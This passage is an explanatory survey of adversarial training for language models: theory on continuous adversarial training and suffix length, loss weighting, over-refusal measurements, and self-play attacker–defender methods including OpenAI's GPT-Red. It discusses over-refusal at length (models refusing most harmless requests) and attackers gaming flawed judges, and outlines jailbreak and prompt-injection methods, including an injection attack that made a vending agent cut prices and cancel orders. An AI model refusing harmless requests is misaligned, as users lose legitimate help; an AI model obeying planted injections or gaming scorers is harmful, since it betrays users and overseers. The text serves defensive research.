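Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model. Their linear transformer reads N examples of inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for a new input, a basic form of in-context learning. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, it instead changes the last M inputs themselves, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the average error under this attack, which up to constant factors is

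(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If σ_min is 1, raising ε from 0 to 2 divides the first part of the bound by 17. Training on larger changes to the embeddings therefore guarantees a smaller error when the attacker changes the inputs. CAT showed this kind of carry-over from embedding changes to input changes.

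The result has limits even within the simplified model. It assumes that the embedding matrix stays the same as ε grows, but if training multiplies all the matrix's singular values by a large number, ε hardly matters. With a fixed matrix, a very large ε pushes the model's prediction towards zero whatever the examples are. No attacker can change such a prediction, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The proof also doesn't cover refusals or persuasion, because the model only does linear regression.

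Experiments show limits to how far robustness carries over to other attacks. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the tokens of a request without rewriting it, and in the *MixAT* tests it was weakest against attacks that change the whole wording, such as PAIR, TAP and persuasion. Attackers trained with IHO later succeeded on about half the requests to models trained with CAT or latent adversarial training, although GCG had rarely succeeded against these models.

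### Short training suffixes and longer attacks

Developers who train on real suffixes must choose how long to make them. Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom but take more time and memory to optimise. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training suffixes can be much shorter than the attacks they protect against.

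They studied a similar linear transformer, in which the attacker perturbs a number of extra examples at the end of the prompt. If the attacker controls M_train examples in training and M_test in the test, the part of the error bound that depends on these numbers is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴

If an attacker makes its suffix four times as long, the numerator grows 16-fold, and doubling the training length cancels this. The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the attack length. This describes how the two lengths grow together, and doesn't mean that training on 11 tokens is enough to stop attacks of 120.

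Fu and colleagues then trained five open models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On every model, GCG's attack success rate (ASR) rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the ASR by at least 30% in all their suffix experiments, including those with 120-token attacks. This training took 13.8 hours on Vicuna, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

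This evidence supports the practical advice better than it supports the square root. If longer attack suffixes raise the ASR and longer training suffixes lower it, the ASR will rise with many different ratios of attack length to training length. A test of the theory would have to show that the ratio with the square root fits better than the others.

The results were mixed for attacks that don't use suffixes. On Vicuna, DeepInception's ASR fell from 76% to 39% after training on 5-token suffixes and to zero after training on 20-token ones. PAIR's ASR fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation held on only some models. Fu and colleagues suggest, as *HarmBench* did, that developers may need to train on more than one kind of attack.

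### Giving more weight to the hardest attacks

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all the attacks in a batch, so one dangerous attack may have little influence among many that already fail. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that changes only this averaging. It weights each attack in proportion to exp(loss/c), where a smaller c concentrates training on the attacks with the highest losses.

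For example, if three attacks have losses of 1, 1 and 3 and c is 1, the third attack gets 79% of the weight. With c at 10 it gets 38%, close to an equal share. The method limits the KL divergence between the weights and equal shares. The most effective version recalculates c for every batch.

On Mistral 7B, this version of WARDEN reduced CAPO's average ASR over four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. The improvement was smaller where the original method was already strong. For CAT on Llama 2, the average fell from 10.6% to 6.5%. The results also depend on the weighting. With a fixed c, the average on Mistral was 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN, and letting the weights move too far from equal also weakened the defender.

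The four kinds of attack were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not include PAIR, TAP or persuasion, which had exposed CAT's weaknesses in the *MixAT* tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that putting more weight on the hardest attacks in training doesn't guarantee resistance to very different ones. Circuit breakers also looked strong until researchers attacked them adaptively.

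### Over-refusal and lost capability

A model can become more robust just by refusing more requests, so its attack success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of how helpful it still is to ordinary users. Developers often use multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, or ARC, which has school science questions. These tests can miss over-refusal completely. Researchers usually run them without the chat template, the markers that separate speakers, but run safety tests with it. ARC also only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model that would refuse in a chat can still score well.

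MMLU scores alone can be misleading. In the *MixAT* tests, R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, against 56.2% for undefended Zephyr, but answered only 30% of the simple harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues had written those questions after noticing that R2D2 would refuse "Tell me a story" but respond to "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests used in training are mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. The group's own CAT and CAPO models were similarly sensitive to phrasing but refused far fewer of the harmless questions.

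MixAT, too, looks less favourable on a fuller set of measures. The table shows its four main models before and after training. In MT-Bench, scored here from 0 to 100, a language model grades open-ended answers in conversation.

| | Any attack succeeds | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% → 15% | 56.2% → 55.8% | 61.4 → 54.3 | 98.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% → 25% | 60.8% → 59.1% | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0% → 40.0% |
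| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% → 15% | 77.7% → 75.6% | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% → 7.5% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% |

The MMLU scores hardly changed, but three of the four models ended up refusing more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Few companies would release a general assistant that did this. CAT made these models refuse harmless requests about as often and protected them much less.

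WARDEN can make over-refusal worse. Combining it with CAPO on Zephyr cut the average ASR from 22.6% to 12.1%, but also cut the share of simple harmless questions the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN with CAT stopped every attack but answered only 65% of these questions, while another let 4.5% of attacks through and answered all of them. The second version would probably be better for a public chatbot.

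Fu and Wang measured the quality of answers by how often a judge model preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length. CAT lowered this win rate on Mistral from 91% to 16%. To reduce the damage, they proposed ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, because their error bound is smallest when these values are neither very large nor very small. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT raised the win rate to 29% on Mistral and from 37% to 65% on Vicuna, with slightly weaker protection against most attacks, but lowered it from 46% to 30% on Llama 3.1.

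It is unclear whether the penalty caused the gains. ER-CAT also lowered the weight on the adversarial losses from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty had little consistent effect, and the reported results don't include a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT and CAT leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, which a developer can multiply by a number λ before adding them to the originals. Setting λ to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 applies the full effect of the training. For MixAT on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 led to heavy over-refusal.

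## Training attacker and defender together

R2D2 and MixAT adapt their attacks as the defender changes, but their search method stays the same. A language model that writes attacks can also change its method if its training continues. Self-play trains the attacker and defender together, each against the current version of the other.

### Why a frozen attacker stops helping

Suppose a developer freezes the attacker's weights and trains the railway assistant against it. The attacker always asks about either the buffet car or a fruit stall, and the assistant soon learns to deflect both questions. After that, every attack fails and every reply gets the same reward, so the assistant learns nothing more, even if a question about the children's menu would still make it mention pineapple. It may also have overfitted to this attacker by learning too narrow a rule, such as deflecting any message that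 contains the word "buffet".

The developer can train a new attacker and repeat the process. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe this alternation as the standard procedure and criticise it as inefficient and potentially unstable. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, add that the attacker overfits to weaknesses the defender is about to lose, while the defender always lags behind the newest attacks. An early alternating method was MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming, 2023). Wallace and colleagues list it among earlier work that either used untrained attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few settings.

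In self-play, the attacker's rewards change within a few updates. Once the assistant deflects buffet questions, the attacker gets no reward for asking them, and training shifts it toward questions that still work. The assistant then has new failures to learn from.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training the attacker alongside the defender makes a difference, using tasks in which the attacker tries to make a model break its system prompt. They trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender and refine its attacks, and a model trained by self-play. On attacks outside the training data, the defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A frozen attacker that can send queries adapts within one attack, but because its weights are fixed, it starts the next one with the same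 tendencies.

### What can go wrong

Attacker and defender may keep changing without either getting better. Suppose the railway assistant can guard against only one of two questions at a time. The attacker asks about the buffet car until the assistant learns to deflect that question, then switches to the fruit stall. The assistant learns to deflect the new question but forgets the buffet car, so the attacker can switch back. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. At this equilibrium, each side chooses between the two questions at random with equal probability, and the attack works half the time. If each side trains only against the other's latest version, their strategies may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. A real model can learn to guard against both questions, so the practical danger is that it forgets earlier defences.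 Training against older attackers helps to prevent this.

Another danger is mode collapse, where the attacker settles on one kind of attack because that is enough to beat the current defender. The defender then trains on as narrow a range of attacks as it would against a frozen attacker.

Some attacks earn a reward without being legitimate, such as a harmless question whose answer the judge wrongly counts as a success, or an edit to a file that no outsider could reach.

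Self-play also gives the defender a stronger incentive to refuse every request than other adversarial training does, because the attacks keep getting harder and a refusal always stops them.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses the same model as attacker and defender. As attacker, the model receives a simple request and rewrites it as an attack. As defender, it then receives the attack, without the reasoning behind it, and replies. The method addresses the refusal problem partly by including harmless requests. The attacker has to make these look suspicious without changing their meaning, and it wins if the defender refuses.

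The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the possible results include:

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

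If half the prompts are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. The attacker gets the defender's total with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Outside this part, both roles earn a smaller reward for using the correct output format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless.

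Liu and colleagues found that training one model on opposite rewards required normalising the advantages separately for each role. They also mixed in ordinary conversations when training on the game alone would have made the model's open-ended answers worse.

Their paper gives a theoretical guarantee for a simplified version of the game. The judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at a Nash equilibrium can't be below 0. If some prompt led to a lower score than this average, the attacker would gain by sending it every time, and the game would not be at equilibrium. So at equilibrium, every possible prompt gets a reply that scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

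This result gives only a limited guarantee about real models. It covers safety only as the judge measures it, so a harmful reply that the judge scores above 0 satisfies the guarantee. The argument also assumes an attacker that could switch to any prompt, whereas a trained attacker explores only prompts that it has some chance of writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The theorem therefore describes where training is heading, but doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is safe.

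The experiments used five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a frozen defender. That attacker ended up using only a few themes, whatever request it started from. Self-play also cut the attack success rate (ASR) against models with ordinary safety training by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

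### Two models with different goals

Paulus, who also led the work on AdvPrompter, and his colleagues object to the two main features of Self-RedTeam, its shared weights and its zero-sum game. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is by definition an unsafe defender, so the two roles need separate weights. They also think a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. Suppose an attack confuses the railway assistant so badly that it replies with gibberish. The defender loses because gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good way of declining, so the attacker wins. The attacker learns to cause confusion, and the defender gets little practice against attacks that someone might want to use.

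Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a different goal. The attacker tries to get the defender to comply as fully as possible when the original request is harmful, and to avoid the request as much as possible when it is harmless. In both cases it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish doesn't help. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject.

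AdvGame's judge compares two replies at a time instead of scoring each one. Paulus and colleagues consider comparisons more reliable, because scores are less consistent across contexts and easier to exploit. The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge first checks whether each version keeps the original meaning. A version that changes the meaning cannot beat one that keeps it, and if both change it, neither wins. Both models then learn from the winning and losing texts through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which IHO also uses.

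Generating the texts with slowly changing copies of the two models also makes training steadier. After each update, the copies' weights move only a small fraction of the way toward those of the newest versions. Each model therefore trains against something like an average of its opponent's recent versions, which should also make cycling less likely. DPO can use these texts even though the current models didn't write them.

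### Joint training with GRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, June 2026) tried joint training with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable for this purpose. Its method, AdvGRPO, makes GRPO work by controlling the pace and the rewards.

The attacker trains alone first. If both models start from scratch, the defender wins nearly every exchange, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one, and neither model learns much. After the attacker's solo training, the two models take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. Half of the requests in the defender's training are harmless, and it earns rewards for answering those helpfully.

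The attacker has separate rewards for the reply it obtains and for the quality of its own prompt. The score for the reply is

A = a × (c + d) / 200

where a is how well the reply fits the goal, c is how harmful it is, and d is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A reply that is off the subject scores zero however detailed it is. The method normalises each reward within its group before adding them. Suppose the scores for replies typically differ from their average by 0.5, and the scores for prompts by 0.05. If the program simply added them, prompt quality would have a tenth of the influence. Normalising first puts them on the same scale, and the developer can then choose their weights.

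The study also trained attackers for multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. Against GPT-4.1, an attacker based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an ASR of 91% on HarmBench's requests, up from 60% before training. A version of the same model with its refusal training removed reached only 55%, so willingness to attack is not enough to make a model skilled at it. The joint training, however, used only single-message attacks.

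Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three methods on the same defender, Qwen 2.5 7B. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreak prompts. The last two columns show the share of harmless requests that the model answered, and the size in brackets is that of the attacker:

| Training method | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak, harmless answered | XSTest answered |
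|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO (7B) | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO (14B) | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame gave the best protection. AdvGRPO over-refused much less on XSTest, but with the larger attacker it refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests than AdvGame did, so the ranking for usefulness depends on the test. The figures for Self-RedTeam are much worse than those its developers reported, and they come from the developers of AdvGame, a rival method. All the attacks in the table are also fixed prompts that were not adapted to these defenders. Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

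The larger attacker produced a safer defender, which supports the idea that a defender needs a strong opponent. An experiment that removed the AdvGRPO attacker's head start also supports this idea. The ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, averaged over three runs. But the standard deviation between the runs without the head start was 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

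AdvGRPO's main weakness was mode collapse. By the end of training, its attacker almost always presented requests in the same kind of fictional setting, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why the defender did poorly on DAN. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One had almost no effect. The other raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the ASR from 84% to 73%, but the new attacks mostly reworded the same idea. They conclude that the reward has to measure the variety of strategies, since randomness in the tokens doesn't produce it. They also stopped training the defender as soon as the attacker's rewards levelled off, to avoid overfitting it to the attacker's narrow range of attacks.

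### GPT-Red's tools and limits

OpenAI has applied self-play at a much larger scale with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red attacks many kinds of agent and concentrates on prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described automated red teaming with reinforcement learning for the company's browser agent.

GPT-Red's threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, assumes an outsider who can plant text in one place. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the tool response or file it is allowed to change. It can't change privileged material, such as a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent. In some tasks, the attack must also fit the format of the tool response or stay below a certain length.

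GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal for writing files and running code. The other sends a draft attack to the defender and returns what happened, often with token probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can therefore write a short program to test dozens of variations and submit the best one, much as a human red-teamer would.

OpenAI adapted most of the training tasks from those it already uses to teach its models ordinary skills. A web search task, for example, becomes adversarial when GPT-Red can replace one of the results. Other tasks cover email, calendars, coding and calls to a developer's own functions. In some, GPT-Red has to create an image that contains the injection, such as a web banner or a scanned document. Reusing tasks lets the range of attacks grow with the range of work agents do.

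### The training loop

Each round of Wallace and colleagues' algorithm goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak a password.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits a final one. The program discards the defender's replies to the drafts.
3. Automatic checks, some of them rules and some of them language models, decide whether the attack respects the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
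4. The program inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its work from there.
5. The program computes the rewards and updates both models.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. To earn its own, the defender has to ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task. Suppose a user asks the defender to summarise a travel page, and GPT-Red plants an instruction on it to recommend pineapple juice. If the defender obeys the instruction, GPT-Red earns its reward. If the defender refuses to read the page, neither earns a reward, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

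Jailbreak tasks use a judge that scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender is trained to lower it. One filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. Without this filter, the attacker could be rewarded for replies that only restate harmful content from the prompt, a problem Nguyen and colleagues found in translation attacks. A second filter rejects prompts that don't look like plausible conversations.

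These checks don't catch everything. Some attackers in OpenAI's experiments specialised in requests that exploited ambiguous instructions or flaws in the automatic scoring, so the defender lost without doing anything a user would object to. Wallace and colleagues say they inspected the validity checks and found them highly effective, but they give no error rate.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on some ordinary tasks to preserve its general abilities.

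### Several defenders at once

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. To counter this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks. If one railway assistant deflects questions about the buffet and another deflects questions about fruit stalls, an attacker with only one attack fails against one of them. It does better by probing each defender first and choosing an attack to suit it.

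To check that this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each defender. This is indirect evidence of diversity, since two attacks can work on different models and still rest on the same idea. They also didn't use any of the usual diversity measures to compare these attacks with those from a single-defender run.

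Better evidence against cycling is that later versions of the attacker beat almost every version of the defender, early and late, more often than earlier attackers did. An attacker that was cycling would have become worse at beating earlier defenders. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and collapsed more often.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red outside its training tasks, on scenarios from the 2025 contest. It found a successful injection for GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent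 order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red through self-play before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against an attacker whose weights no longer changed. This brings back the risk of overfitting to the attacker, although the variety of GPT-Red's attacks reduces it. OpenAI plans to use a stronger attacker for later models.

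To check for overfitting, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these test sets, and 89% in the best case. This is good evidence that the training carried over to new situations, but nearly half of the attacks in the hardest set may still have worked. Scoring errors account for some of these failures, since Wallace and colleagues note that such errors can make a perfect score impossible.

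Robustness to one class of direct injections, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. In a new exercise based on the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

That last figure is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 at least once. With 50 attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success could be from about 4%, if a few scenarios account for all the successes, to 87% or more, if the successes are spread evenly. To judge how GPT-5.6 would fare against a persistent attacker, a developer needs the rate per scenario. But OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards in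 its products, and those would make a real attack harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for known injections, as the share that each model resisted:

| Where the injection is | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search results and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The steady rise since then is consistent with the claim that these attacks helped. But the models differ in many other ways, and there is no published version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The controlled experiments on a smaller model are therefore better evidence that self-play itself was responsible.

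Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and showed no sign of refusing legitimate requests by default in tests for over-refusal. This is plausible because training rewarded the model for completing the user's task.

### How much the results prove

OpenAI trained the attacker, trained the defender on its attacks, and then tested the defender mostly with the same attacker. The 4% and 0.05% figures could be low partly because GPT-5.6 has learned GPT-Red's style. The human-written attacks from the 2025 contest are a useful check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one that the scoring had wrongly counted as a success. However, those attacks were written for earlier models, and resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, as Google found when it replayed its stored prompts against Gemini 2.5.

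The improvement also seems to be confined to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red was trained on most. It had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks, and OpenAI reports that in a test with multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness even to injections "remains far from solved", and that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

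They hope for a cycle in which each more robust model trains a stronger attacker. A defender that almost never fails could slow this cycle. At an attack success rate of 0.05%, about 97% of groups of 64 independent attempts would contain no success to learn from. GPT-Red partly avoids this problem because it refines its attacks before submitting them and often sees token probabilities. Training against older and weaker defenders also provides some successes.

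Outside testers examined GPT-5.6 before its release, but they concentrated on jailbreaks, so their work doesn't confirm or refute the results for prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours, though the institute knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.
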